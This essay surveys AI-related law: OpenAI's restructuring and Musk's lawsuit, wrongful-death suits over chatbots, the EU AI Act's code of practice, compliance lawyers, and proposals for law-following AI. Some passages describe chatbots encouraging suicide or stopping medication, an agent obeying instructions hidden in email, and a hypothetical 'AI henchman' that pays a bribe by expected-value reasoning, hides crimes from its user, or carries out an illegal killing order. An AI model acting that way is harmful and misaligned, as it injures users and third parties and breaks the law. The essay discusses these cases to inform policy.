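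OpenAI (2025) rejected the legal case in a letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Its lawyers denied that the company had breached any charitable trust and wrote that the critics' positions "echo those of OpenAI's competitors". Obsolete, which obtained the letter, thought the company mainly feared delays to its fundraising. The two attorneys general could still block the deal, so OpenAI had a strong reason to bargain.

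The attorneys general let OpenAI's restructuring go ahead on 28 October 2025, with conditions. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only the mission, not investors' returns. The nonprofit's safety committee can order the company to hold back a model, even one that meets the company's own risk limits. OpenAI also agreed to notify the attorneys general of significant changes in its governance.

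These terms are stricter than the Delaware default on the point that matters most for catastrophic risk, but their effect depends on the people applying them, and the two boards had nearly the same members when the deal closed. It is hard to say how much the campaign achieved. OpenAI reversed itself 18 days after the letter went out, but the attorneys general were already reviewing the plan and had the power that the signatories lacked.

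#### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, sued in federal court in 2024 to enforce its charitable purpose, claiming that its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, had betrayed the charity and enriched themselves. A donor has a better claim to sue over a charity's conduct than the general public does. But Musk had also started a rival company, xAI, and OpenAI's lawyers made this clear to the jury.

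Others joined the dispute through amicus briefs, which let people who aren't parties to a case offer the court their arguments. Encode, a nonprofit that had backed California's SB 1047, filed one in December 2024, arguing that the public has an interest in a charity controlling such a technology because directors of a public benefit corporation owe the public no duty that it can enforce. Twelve former OpenAI employees, represented by the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, filed another in April 2025. They wrote that nonprofit control was central to OpenAI's mission and to how it had recruited its staff, so removing that control would violate the mission.

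The trial lasted three weeks in Oakland in the spring of 2026. According to Ruwitch (2026), Musk wanted OpenAI and its partner Microsoft to pay up to $150 billion into OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and he wanted Altman and Brockman removed. On 18 May a nine-person jury found that he had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but the judge accepted its finding the same day, as CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reported. Each of his three claims had a different cutoff date, and any harm Musk suffered before that date did not count. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives dates between August 2021 and August 2022.

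No court has decided whether OpenAI betrayed its charitable purpose. The case ended over timing, according to a comment quoted by The Mendocino Voice (2026). Musk said he would appeal. For now, the only enforceable safety terms from the dispute are those the attorneys general negotiated without a trial.

### Garcia, Raine and whether a chatbot is a product

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot app Character.ai, and Google, its business partner. Her son Sewell Setzer had died by suicide at 14 after becoming attached to a chatbot based on a character from "Game of Thrones". She alleged that the company did not alert her or offer him help when he expressed suicidal thoughts.

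Garcia's lawyers came from the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, which describe their work in a petition attached to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026). The Social Media Victims Law Center formed in 2021 in response to the effects of social media on young people's mental health. Federal law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so lawyers in that field learned to sue over how a platform works. Garcia's lawyers used the same approach against a chatbot, in what they call the first wrongful-death suit against an AI company in the United States.

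Strict product liability applies to products, so it matters whether a chatbot is one. A person harmed by a service or an idea usually has to prove negligence or find another claim. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by two people who had needed liver transplants after eating mushrooms they had picked with the help of an encyclopedia. The court treated the book itself as a product, but not the mistaken ideas in it. It contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them like a compass.

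In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of Garcia's case. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for practicing lawyers, she treated the chatbot as a product to the extent that the claims arose from design defects, such as missing safeguards, and not from the ideas it expressed. She also declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was protected speech, a question Peter Salib had written about.

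The distinction is sensible but hard to apply. A missing age check is plainly a design choice, but a habit of agreeing with whatever the user says is harder to classify, because engineers produce it through training and users encounter it only as words. The ruling came before trial, when a judge has to assume the plaintiff's allegations are true, and it doesn't bind other courts. Field (2026) reported in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* that in October 2026 OpenAI was still arguing to another federal court in Florida that ChatGPT can't be a product.

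No jury will review Conway's ruling. Character.ai and Google agreed in early 2026 to settle several families' suits. Character.ai filed for bankruptcy in October, planning to sell the business under court supervision and to close the platform if nobody would keep it running, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026).

The second case is ongoing. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son Adam, who had discussed suicidal thoughts with ChatGPT for months. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) includes claims for strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Fortune (2025) that the case would examine whether OpenAI had "rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market".

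In February 2026 a San Francisco judge grouped the Raines' case with 11 other suits against OpenAI and paused them all until a coordinating judge took over. OpenAI supported the grouping and the Raines opposed it, probably because theirs was the oldest case and would now have to wait for the others. By July there were about two dozen suits. Swift (2026) thought the litigation could take years, and reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more suits. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits in October.

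These suits are about harm to individuals. Even if the Raines won everything they asked for, the judgment would not cover engineered viruses or loss of control. Some people who work on catastrophic risk support the suits anyway, partly because they think families deserve compensation and partly for the information the cases might make public.

### What a lawsuit can force into the open

In a lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery, and can question witnesses under oath. Litigators can therefore obtain evidence that researchers can't get by testing a released model, such as the emails in which managers decided to release it. A witness who lies risks prosecution, and a company that destroys evidence risks penalties from the judge.

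Edelson's claim about a rushed release needs evidence from inside OpenAI. Suppose the Raines' lawyers found a memo showing that safety staff had asked for three more months of testing and a manager had refused because a competitor was about to launch. The memo would help prove that OpenAI was careless with Adam. It would also interest people worried about biological weapons, because the same managers might face the same choice over a more dangerous model.

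A case from April 2026 involved a woman who sued OpenAI because she feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. The judge ordered the company to give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. No outside researcher could have obtained those logs. But they contain what one user and a chatbot wrote to each other, and would not by themselves explain how OpenAI had decided what to do about him.

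Evidence disclosed to lawyers may also stay hidden from the public. Adam Raine's chat logs are under seal. Settlements usually end discovery, and the Garcia case settled. Musk's trial was more open. Altman and former board members testified, and the board members discussed their decision to fire him in 2023, according to SAN's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI*. Musk lost, but people who study how AI companies govern themselves now have sworn accounts of the firing.

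### Whether suing the companies makes AI safer

Some people in AI safety think lawsuits do more harm than good. They argue that lawyers for a company that fears being sued will recommend warnings, age checks and stricter terms of service, none of which helps anyone find out whether a much more capable system would stay under control. They also expect the largest companies to absorb the damages, and they worry that the companies' safety staff will stop cooperating with organizations that help plaintiffs.

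The events after the Raine suit fit part of this objection. Thubron reported in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with users under 18, then loosened other mental health restrictions a month later. These are narrow changes to a consumer product, but there's no sign that OpenAI took people away from other safety work to make them, which the objection needs to show.

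A suit filed in October 2026 provides better support for the skeptics. The parents of Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT helped her stop taking her medication before she died. Their lawyers cite the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rulebook for its models. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, the rulebook forbids reproducing copyrighted text whatever the user wants, while its guidance against giving regulated medical advice carries less authority. The lawyers argue that OpenAI therefore knew how to write a firm rule and chose not to write one for medicine.

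That is good lawyering, but it also gives companies a reason to publish less about how their models are supposed to behave. Weil's proposal could discourage safety testing for much the same reason. Laws such as California's SB 53, which require large developers to publish their safety plans, reduce this risk because companies can't respond to lawsuits by publishing nothing.

Supporters of the suits answer that AI companies have no experience of making superhuman systems safe and might do it badly anyway, so it's odd to worry about distracting them. They think the harm to the companies' reputations matters more than the damages, because investors notice lawsuits and OpenAI was planning to sell shares to the public. Officials also find it easier to act on harm to a named child than on a forecast. The Los Angeles Times credits the suits with prompting California politicians to pass bills on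 chatbot safety.

The supporters are right about redress, because the families have few other ways of getting it, and the lawsuits do seem to influence legislators. Claims on both sides about the effect on catastrophic risk are mostly guesswork. Character.ai, once valued at $1 billion, blamed its bankruptcy partly on legal trouble, while OpenAI, valued at $852 billion, kept growing. Lawsuits may therefore hurt small companies most, although large companies build most of the models that could cause a catastrophe.

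### What litigators need from engineers

A chatbot's output is partly random, so the same question can produce a safe answer one time and a dangerous one the next. Suppose a model fails badly in 1 of every 200 conversations of a certain kind. If the company's expert tries 50 such conversations, there is a 78% chance that none will fail. A user who has 300 of them has a 78% chance of at least one failure. The company and the user could both describe their results honestly and leave a jury with opposite impressions.

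Chat logs prove what a chatbot wrote, but whether anyone also needs to reproduce the failure depends on the legal test. In California, a plaintiff can show that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and the logs may be enough for that. A plaintiff can also argue that the design's risks outweighed its benefits, which usually means comparing it with a safer design. An engineer might then have to replay the conversation many times, with and without the proposed safeguard, and count the failures.

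She would need the same version of the model, the hidden instructions the company gave it, and whatever it had stored about the user from earlier chats. Outsiders don't have these, and companies retire models quickly. OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the model in the Wan case, from its consumer app the day after Wan died. A litigator who doesn't know to ask for the stored version early may find it no longer exists.

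Causation is harder to prove, and *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), published by a University of Minnesota law journal, identifies it as the likely sticking point. OpenAI says that Adam Raine had suicidal thoughts from the age of 11, that people around him had ignored his cries for help, and that he had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms. Edelson replies that Adam used it in "the very way it was programmed to act". Replaying his conversations with a safeguard in place can show that the answers would have changed, but a psychiatrist would have to give an opinion on whether different answers would have saved him.

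The suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people, come closer to catastrophic risk. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, a victim's widow says ChatGPT "failed to connect the dots" in its conversations with the accused gunman. OpenAI answers that a chatbot isn't liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime. A developer could make the same argument if a terrorist used its model to make a virus, and the court would again have to ask what the attacker could have learned elsewhere. Biosecurity researchers already try to measure that, so their work could be used as evidence.

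The lawyers in the coordinated ChatGPT cases expect terabytes of documents and many expert witnesses. They need people who can recognize which documents matter, such as a training log in which engineers raised the reward for answers that users liked. Many of the people best able to do this work for AI companies, used to work for them under confidentiality agreements, or rely on them for access to models. The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns on the harms of consumer technology, has supported the Raines, and academic computer scientists can also testify. Some of the experts in Musk's trial were easier to find, because two were law professors who testified about OpenAI's corporate structure, a subject many Americans are qualified to testify on.

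## European lawyers who write the general-purpose AI rules and those who apply them

The European Union wrote duties for developers into its AI Act of 2024, whereas families in the United States who sue a chatbot company have to persuade a court that it owed them a duty. Much of the legal work in Europe is therefore interpreting the duties in the Act. A small number of lawyers help draft and interpret the rules for the most capable models. Many more, mostly privacy officers, compliance managers and company counsel, apply the Act in businesses that buy their AI from someone else.

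### What the Act asks of frontier developers

The Act's heaviest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The term covers large-scale harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission's examples, as quoted by ASIS International, an association for security professionals, include making chemical or biological weapons easier to develop and losing control of a model. The category is broader than catastrophic risk because it includes threats to fundamental rights, which may not involve any deaths.

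Article 55 requires the developers of these models to:

- evaluate the model with standardized methods that reflect the state of the art, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack

The Act states these duties briefly, without specifying how many tests are enough or whether a model that gives a virologist slightly better advice than a textbook is too risky to release. It leaves such details to a code of practice, which developers can follow to show compliance until formal European standards exist. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign still has the same duties and must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them.

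### How the safety chapter came about

The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the code in the autumn of 2024. Three of the four working groups dealt with systemic risk. According to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they covered risk assessment, technical measures and companies' internal governance. Their work became a single chapter on safety and security. The three chairs, none of them a lawyer by training, were Matthias Samwald, an AI researcher in Vienna; Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist; and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

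The chairs published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. After each one, they collected comments through an online survey, working group meetings and separate workshops with the developers. Developers know best which measures are workable, but the workshops also gave the companies the chapter would bind an extra chance to soften it. The final version came out on 10 July 2025, three weeks before the duties took effect. The European Commission describes the code as three separately authored chapters. All developers of general-purpose models can use the transparency and copyright chapters, while the safety chapter matters only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

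Christoph Winter, the director of LawAI, advised the AI Office on the law while the experts drafted the safety chapter. The institute's annual report calls this a "unique legal advisory role" but doesn't specify which provisions he worked on, and nobody outside the institute seems to have described his contribution publicly. The drafters needed a lawyer to check each commitment against the Act and make sure that terms kept the same meaning throughout. A code of practice can explain the Act but can't add to it, so if a commitment had gone well beyond Article 55, companies could have objected that the experts were legislating.

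The annual report describes the code as "a voluntary guidance framework". That is more accurate than Winter's opening message in the same report, which calls it the world's first comprehensive legal framework for general-purpose AI models. LawAI lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the signatories. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, and xAI accepted only the safety chapter.

### One commitment, word by word

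In the safety chapter's first commitment, the signatories promise to adopt "a state-of-the-art Safety and Security Framework", a document that explains how the company will find and control systemic risks.

Most of that commitment is legal drafting. "Signatories" limits the promise to the companies that made it. "Adopt" refers to something a company has either done or not done by a date the chapter sets. The company must confirm its framework at least two weeks before it puts the model on the European market, then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. An official could check all of this without technical knowledge of AI.

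The same official could not check whether a company's safety methods are "state-of-the-art". Lawyers like the phrase because it lets a rule keep up with technology without an amendment. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, uses it for data security, where it works fairly well because security engineers broadly agree on what a competent company does. No expert would defend a hospital that stores its patients' passwords in readable form, for example. Experts on dangerous AI capabilities have no comparable list of obvious failures. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) has signatories recognize that finding the most effective safety methods "remains an evolving challenge".

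The company must also state in the framework which risks it will accept. For each of the main systemic risks, it defines measurable tiers, mostly based on what the model can do, and applies a safety margin for errors in testing. Suppose a developer decides that a model is unacceptable if it completes 20% of a set of simulated attacks on company networks. Its testers measure 14%. The developer adds a margin of five percentage points, which brings the result to 19%, and releases the model. Two months later, an outside team gives the same model better tools and more attempts at each task, and it completes 23%.

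The lawyers' part of this worked, because the developer had to set its limit in advance, in writing, and a regulator can now see that the model is over it. The problem was the five-point margin. Choosing it well requires knowing how much scores usually rise when more skillful testers try, and evaluation researchers are only beginning to collect this data. If scores usually rise by ten points, a developer could follow its framework exactly and still regularly release dangerous models.

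The chapter also expects developers to bring in independent evaluators, with an exception for a company that has searched properly and can't find a qualified one. Careful drafters include such exceptions because courts dislike duties that nobody can perform. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the AI Office's unit for these models as small and the pool of qualified independent evaluators as "thinner still". If the pool doesn't grow, companies could end up using the exception routinely.

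### Writing the commentary

LawAI's European team spent much of late 2025 on the *Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law*, which it began publishing with the University of Cambridge in early 2026. A legal commentary explains, provision by provision, what each phrase of a statute probably means, what other scholars think and how it fits with the rest of the law. German lawyers in particular consult one before anything else. The AI Act has 113 articles, 180 introductory recitals and 13 annexes, and there is almost no case law on general-purpose models, so a good commentary could have more influence now than it would in an established field.

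About a dozen outside contributors write for the commentary, and the institute's staff edit it. The obvious criticism is that Winter advised on the safety chapter and his institute now explains the law that the chapter implements. An adviser can tell readers why the drafters chose a particular word, but he is less likely to conclude that the word was a mistake or that a commitment goes further than the Act allows. Outside contributors reduce this problem, though the institute's editors still review the text last. A company that disagrees with the commentary can argue its own reading before the EU's Court of Justice, whose judges don't have to defer to any commentary.

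### Lawyers and engineers at the AI Office

LawAI describes its research scholar position as a one-year visiting role for developing a career in AI law and policy, with a salary of €90,000 to €155,000. The scholars who moved from LawAI to the AI Office had therefore probably spent up to a year studying the Act before they began to enforce it. Few other places offer that preparation, but it also means a donor-funded institute trains some of the regulator's staff.

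The European Commission says the AI Office has more than 125 staff, including lawyers and technology specialists, but it doesn't appear to have published how many there are of each. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports a more recent figure from Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology policy. In 2026, after the news about Anthropic's Mythos model, she was asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules, and she said that 40 of the office's 140 staff work on AI safety. This doesn't show how many of the staff are lawyers, because the 40 may include some and the other 100 may include engineers.

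The AI Office gained much stronger powers in August 2026. Virkkunen said that from then on developers would have to comply with its requests for information and, where necessary, for access to models. Lawyers can write these requests and defend them in court. But if a developer hands over the results of 400 tests, someone also has to notice whether the testers gave the model only one attempt at each task when an attacker would make 50.

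The Office has trouble hiring such people. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* attributes this to low pay, slow procedures and pressure to recruit from across the member states. Winter told the European Parliament in July 2025 that the Office's whole budget was smaller than the €190 million that Meta had reportedly offered one researcher. Almost nobody gets such an offer, but an engineer with several years at a frontier company would still take a large pay cut to move to Brussels. A lawyer from a research institute or a ministry might lose much less, so low pay is likely to leave the Office shorter of evaluators than of lawyers.

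MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reported that the Office planned to add 53 people to centralize enforcement and run a regulatory sandbox, where companies try out products under supervision. This work is different from testing frontier models. The think tank Pour Demain, whose report Lawfare cites, recommends having at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone, which is more than the entire Office employed when Virkkunen gave her figure.

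For breaches of the general-purpose rules, the Office can fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more. Transformer gives the limit as 7%, but that is the Act's maximum for prohibited uses, such as social scoring. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, 3% is €600 million, enough to make its lawyers contest every technical finding. If the Office lacked the engineers to answer them, it would have to settle or lose the case.

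### The lawyers who apply the law

Katalina Hernandez, the privacy and compliance lawyer who wants to make AI safety law a field of legal practice, thinks people worried about catastrophic risk have forgotten the stage after rules are drafted. She is now head of legal at EquiStamp, a company that evaluates AI systems. She says she reads safety papers, reproduces their main claims and matches them to legal duties. She has also worked on the drafting side, publishing a guide in April 2025 for AI safety researchers who wanted to respond to an EU consultation on frontier AI.

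Hernandez argues that once a legislature passes a law, someone in each company has to turn it into procedures, and that person usually knows less about AI safety than anyone else involved. Lawyers who understand the technology are scarce, and nearly all of them go into policy research or standards. If the people left in the companies don't care about a rule's purpose, she expects them to satisfy only its wording until fines begin.

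She traces this view to her law degree in London, where most of her classmates already worked as clerks, paralegals or caseworkers. A practicing barrister once filled in for a regular teacher and taught from the handbook he used in court. The school reprimanded him because none of it would be in the exam.

#### The precedent of data protection officers

Hernandez's main evidence comes from privacy law. Legislators had thought about how the GDPR would be implemented, and they required many organizations to appoint an independent data protection officer who has expert knowledge and reports directly to top management. In 2023 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, coordinated a review of how this requirement had worked in practice. Twenty-five authorities took part and analyzed more than 17,000 responses.

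Hernandez correctly reports that the regulators found officers who lacked enough resources or expert knowledge, weren't given the tasks the law assigns to them, had conflicts of interest, lacked independence, or had no proper reporting line to management. Her summary leaves out that most officers who responded said they had the skills they needed, received regular training and took no instructions on how to do their job. People tend to overrate their own competence, so these answers don't cancel the problems, but they make "failure" too strong a word for the whole arrangement.

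Only one of the problems is a lack of knowledge. A course on AI safety would not give an officer a larger budget, remove a conflict of interest or get her a meeting with the chief executive. The review therefore supports Hernandez's claim that a law can go wrong after it passes, but gives little support to her proposed remedy, training.

Another privacy practitioner objected that Hernandez had misunderstood the role, because Article 39 of the GDPR requires a data protection officer to inform, advise and monitor but gives the officer no power to stop anything. He is right about the text of the law. He had met Meta's data protection team and found them smart, engaging and without meaningful power. Hernandez more or less accepted the point, but said that when a job is only advisory, managers end up ignoring the advice and later asking for someone to make the result compliant.

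This matters for AI because an adviser's influence depends on what happens to a company that ignores her. Officers can tell their managers that a plan is illegal, but the managers can reasonably ask when a company was last fined for doing the same thing. Enforcement has been weak. The privacy campaign group noyb reviewed more than 800 of its own complaints over five years and found that regulators had not decided 85.9% of them. Ireland's regulator, which supervises many of the large American technology companies in Europe, imposed about €4.04 billion in fines over six years but had collected roughly €20 million, or 0.5%.

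Those figures need some care because Noyb counts its own cases, and it picks hard ones against rich defendants. Ireland can't collect a fine until a court confirms it, and companies appeal the biggest ones for years, so most of the €4.02 billion is delayed and may still be paid. Even so, a manager who expects to leave in three years won't worry much about a fine that takes six years to collect.

Hernandez's critic seems to have the stronger argument here. Fear of a large fine would push even a badly informed company to hire someone competent, but a trained officer can achieve little at a company that doesn't fear penalties. Training and enforcement do help each other, since a well-trained officer can explain a credible threat to her managers, and a regulator learns more from a company whose staff understand the problem. The critic also wants regulators to pursue the worst offenders first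 and build compliance into ordinary tools, as the payment card industry did with its security standard. For AI, that might mean agent software that blocks risky permissions by default, so that a small firm needn't understand why they are risky.

#### What compliance staff know about AI

The other half of Hernandez's case is about who does AI governance in companies. In the IAPP's survey, privacy and legal departments led it most often, ahead of IT at 17%, data teams at 10%, ethics teams at 6% and security teams at 5%. She also cites another IAPP report, in which more than half of those designing AI governance were building it on their privacy programs, and more than 40% were using existing privacy assessments to manage AI risk.

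She highlights the 49% who cited a lack of understanding of AI and the underlying technologies. The number is right, but she gives the report the title of a different IAPP publication. Respondents were naming obstacles that their organizations faced, so the figure doesn't show that 49% of compliance staff fail to understand AI. An engineer, for example, could have ticked that box because of her colleagues in the legal department. The answers also date from before the AI Act took effect, and people may have learned a good deal since. The survey didn't test anybody's knowledge, and someone who understood how language models work could still know nothing about loss of control.

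Hernandez calls another result crucial. Among organizations where the privacy team led AI governance, 67% were confident that they could comply with the AI Act, compared with 36% where IT led and 74% where ethics teams did. The ethics figure is based on at most about 40 of the 671 respondents, so it could easily be off by more than ten points. It's also unclear whether more confident organizations are better prepared. Privacy teams may be right to feel prepared, because much of the Act requires ordinary companies to produce documents, notices and assessments, which these teams have done for years. But IT staff may be less confident because they know how much can go wrong.

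Suppose a privacy officer reviews an AI agent that will read a utility's incoming email, draft replies and run small programs on its network. Her usual assessment covers what personal data the agent sees, the legal basis for using it and how long the utility keeps it. The supplier has good answers, and she rates the project low risk. She has done her job properly by her profession's standards, but her form has no questions about whether a stranger could email the agent hidden instructions that it would obey, or what it could then reach on the network. An hour with someone who tests agents would probably have led her to add both.

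The trade press can mislead small developers about the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. ASIS International told security professionals that the code's chapters apply to "providers of the most advanced general-purpose models" and contain mandates. A small developer who read that could conclude that the code didn't apply to her company, but two of the three chapters are for every developer of a general-purpose model.

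#### Whether ordinary companies matter for catastrophic risk

Hernandez's critics also argue that if AI becomes extremely capable within a few years, governance will matter at only a handful of companies. The safety chapter fits this view, because it covers only a few developers and gives privacy officers at banks and utilities no duties. On that reasoning, someone who can train 50 lawyers should choose those who work at frontier companies or might join the AI Office.

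Hernandez answers that lawyers inside the AI companies are as constrained as the engineers there, but lawyers who advise large customers can influence what those customers buy. If a telecoms group's counsel advises that the safest model also protects the client best, the developer with the weaker safety record loses a contract. This could work, but so far it's only a hope. Buyers would need a way to compare models on safety, and counsel would have to consider risks beyond the client's own.

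Compliance staff have more time to learn than they expected. Lawfare described a proposal, the Digital Omnibus, to delay the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Most of the delay has become law, and the duties now start in December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's July 2026 article "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force".

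### Putting lawyers and researchers in one room

Hernandez helped the organization AI-Plans to run the *AI Safety Law-a-thon* in London and online on 25 and 26 October 2025. The lawyer in each pair would develop the legal strategy, and the researcher would write a risk report to support it, using published work on matters such as rare failures or models that notice when someone is testing them. The organizers set three problems:

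- A system built on a general-purpose model produces discriminatory results. The teams decide whether the model's developer, the software company that adapted it or the broker who used it should pay.
- A software company faces a claim for harm that began in the underlying model, but its contract with the developer pushes liability onto the software company. The teams prepare a countersuit.
- A court tries to reproduce a harmful output in the original model, fails, and blames the company that modified it. The teams explain why this test can mislead.

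Neither member of a pair could solve the last problem alone. Suppose a model gives a discriminatory answer in 1 of every 2,000 conversations, and an insurer's modified version does so at the same rate. The insurer handles 100,000 conversations a month and sees about 50 discriminatory answers. The court's expert tests the original model 300 times and has an 86% chance of finding none. It takes a lawyer to see that the burden of proof is about to fall on the wrong company and a researcher to know how many trials the expert should have run.

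The three problems are commercial disputes with AI safety research added, which was probably a sensible way to attract practicing lawyers. None involves a catastrophe, but the skills would carry over to larger cases, since the researchers were also meant to show lawyers which records to demand from a developer, including logs of attempts to break the model's safeguards.

Hernandez expected mostly law students, but more than 45 lawyers signed up in the first days, including senior counsel from law firms. Technical researchers were harder to find, and the organizers had to advertise for at least 40 more, who could attend for free. This was one event, and Hernandez recruited many of the lawyers from her own network.

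The event page gives an attendance of 140 but not how many were lawyers or joined online. The advisers who judged the work included Chiara Gallese, a legal scholar who belongs to four AI Office working groups, and Ze Shen Chin, who spent more than a decade in the oil and gas industry and contributed to the Code of Practice. Some of the people who shape the European rules therefore met some of those who will apply them. The organizers don't appear to have published the winning entries, any of the legal arguments, or a survey of what participants learned or did differently at work afterwards.

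Hernandez's next project was a European seminar on frontier AI and law with ML4Good, which runs short courses in AI safety. She wanted to teach practicing lawyers, data protection officers, privacy teams and in-house counsel the basics through concepts they already use. The seminar is very probably the "Law Programme" for which ML4Good was recruiting teaching assistants in spring 2026. The application form asked which policy question lawyers or regulators most need better technical context for.

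Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* listed a teaching post for the program and described a five-day course in Prague in September 2026. Teachers would explain how language models are built, how evaluators test them and how red teams attack them, and would write exercises connecting technical decisions to governance. The pay was £1,630, including ten hours of preparation. In five days a lawyer can learn what to ask an evaluator, but not how to judge the answer. ML4Good doesn't appear to have published attendance figures or results, or confirmed that the course took place.

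The listing also says that teachers would mentor legal professionals "transitioning into AI safety and policy work". But Hernandez had complained that lawyers who learn about AI safety leave for policy work, and she wanted to teach people who would return to their compliance departments. The listing's wording may be imprecise, since the board says an AI system wrote it.

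## Law-following AI and legal alignment

Katalina Hernandez wants to train people to apply the law to companies that buy or build AI. Another group of lawyers wants developers to build AI agents that refuse to break the law, and some of them think legal methods could help with alignment more generally.

Cullen O'Keefe, one of LawAI's founders, was making the first argument by 2022, in forum posts that began with *Law-Following AI 1*. One reader called the idea redundant because a system that served human preferences would follow any obviously good law anyway. Whether that is right depends on whose preferences the system serves. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) set out the full proposal in the Fordham Law Review. O'Keefe wrote it with Ketan Ramakrishnan, the Yale professor who objects to relying on liability alone, and Christoph Winter and Janna Tay of LawAI.

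### An agent told to win a contract

Suppose a building company's sales manager tells an AI agent to win a contract to build a public hospital, which would earn the company a $4 million profit. The agent discovers that the official who chooses the builder has gambling debts. A $200,000 "consulting fee" to his brother's firm would raise the company's chance of winning from 30% to 90%.

Developers mostly aim for intent alignment, which means that an agent reliably does what its user intended. Suppose a manager's agent could pay a $200,000 bribe that raises her company's chance of earning $4 million by 60 percentage points. If the manager is honest, an intent-aligned agent won't pay, because she wouldn't want it to. If she is crooked, the agent compares the expected gain of $2.4 million with the bribe and the risk of a fine. If there is a 2% chance that prosecutors find out and fine the company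 $20 million, the expected fine is $400,000. The company comes out $1.8 million ahead on average, so the agent pays.

O'Keefe and colleagues use the term "AI henchman" for an agent that obeys the law only when the consequences of breaking it would be too severe, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit. Criminals might prefer it to a human accomplice, since it wouldn't betray them for a shorter sentence and they could erase its memory. It might even hide the crime from its own user so that she could deny knowing about it. The four lawyers expect henchmen to sell well unless the law intervenes, because every legal limit makes an agent a little less useful to its customer.

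A law-following agent would refuse to pay even on a direct order. It could still prepare the best lawful bid.

### Duties without personhood

Current law has a gap when an AI agent pays a bribe that the manager using it neither requested nor knew about. The manager may lack the intent that the crime requires. The agent is software and has no legal duty to break, so it might make a corrupt payment without anyone committing a crime.

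O'Keefe and his co-authors would close the gap by treating AI agents as "legal actors", which have legal duties even if they have no rights. A corporation is a legal person, so it can own property, make contracts and sue. A legal actor need not have any of these powers, so Salib and Goldstein's proposal to give AI systems property and contract rights goes much further. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez (publishing as Hernandez Delgado, 2025) calls the category the proposal's central innovation but finds an analogue in Spanish law, so it may be less unusual than it sounds.

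A legal duty on an AI agent sets a standard for its behavior. Fines or lawsuits would fall on the people who develop, possess or use agents that don't meet the standard, not on the software itself. Under the proposal, anyone who wants to deploy an agent for the most dangerous uses would first have to show that it follows the law.

Earlier scholars mostly imagined programmers translating particular statutes into code. Because language models can read ordinary legal text, "Law-Following AI" proposes giving agents a general disposition to obey the law, with the agent looking up the rules and consulting a human lawyer in hard cases. The paper treats central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law as most important, but leaves open which other laws to include. It also accepts that an agent might sometimes take an action that could turn out to be illegal.

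O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, think the case for law-following AI is strongest in government. Lawsuits and prosecutions restrain officials less than they restrain companies, because officials often have legal immunity. In one of the article's scenarios, a president in 2032 secretly orders a team of military AI cyber agents to kill her election opponent. A human officer might refuse, leak the order or fear prison, but a loyal AI agent would carry it out. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan therefore want somebody to verify that AI agents obey the law, even when told not to, before the agents receive government power.

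This part of the proposal is the most relevant to catastrophic risk. A lawless government would also have the most reason to evade it, and a president who controls the military could order agents built without the restraint. A legislature would therefore have to impose the requirement, and someone outside the president's control would have to test the agents.

Winter recommended law-following AI to the European Parliament in July 2025. That December, LawAI extended the idea to treaties. If two countries promised not to attack each other's power grids, for example, each could deploy agents that refuse to carry out such attacks, which might make the promise easier to believe.

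### Legal alignment

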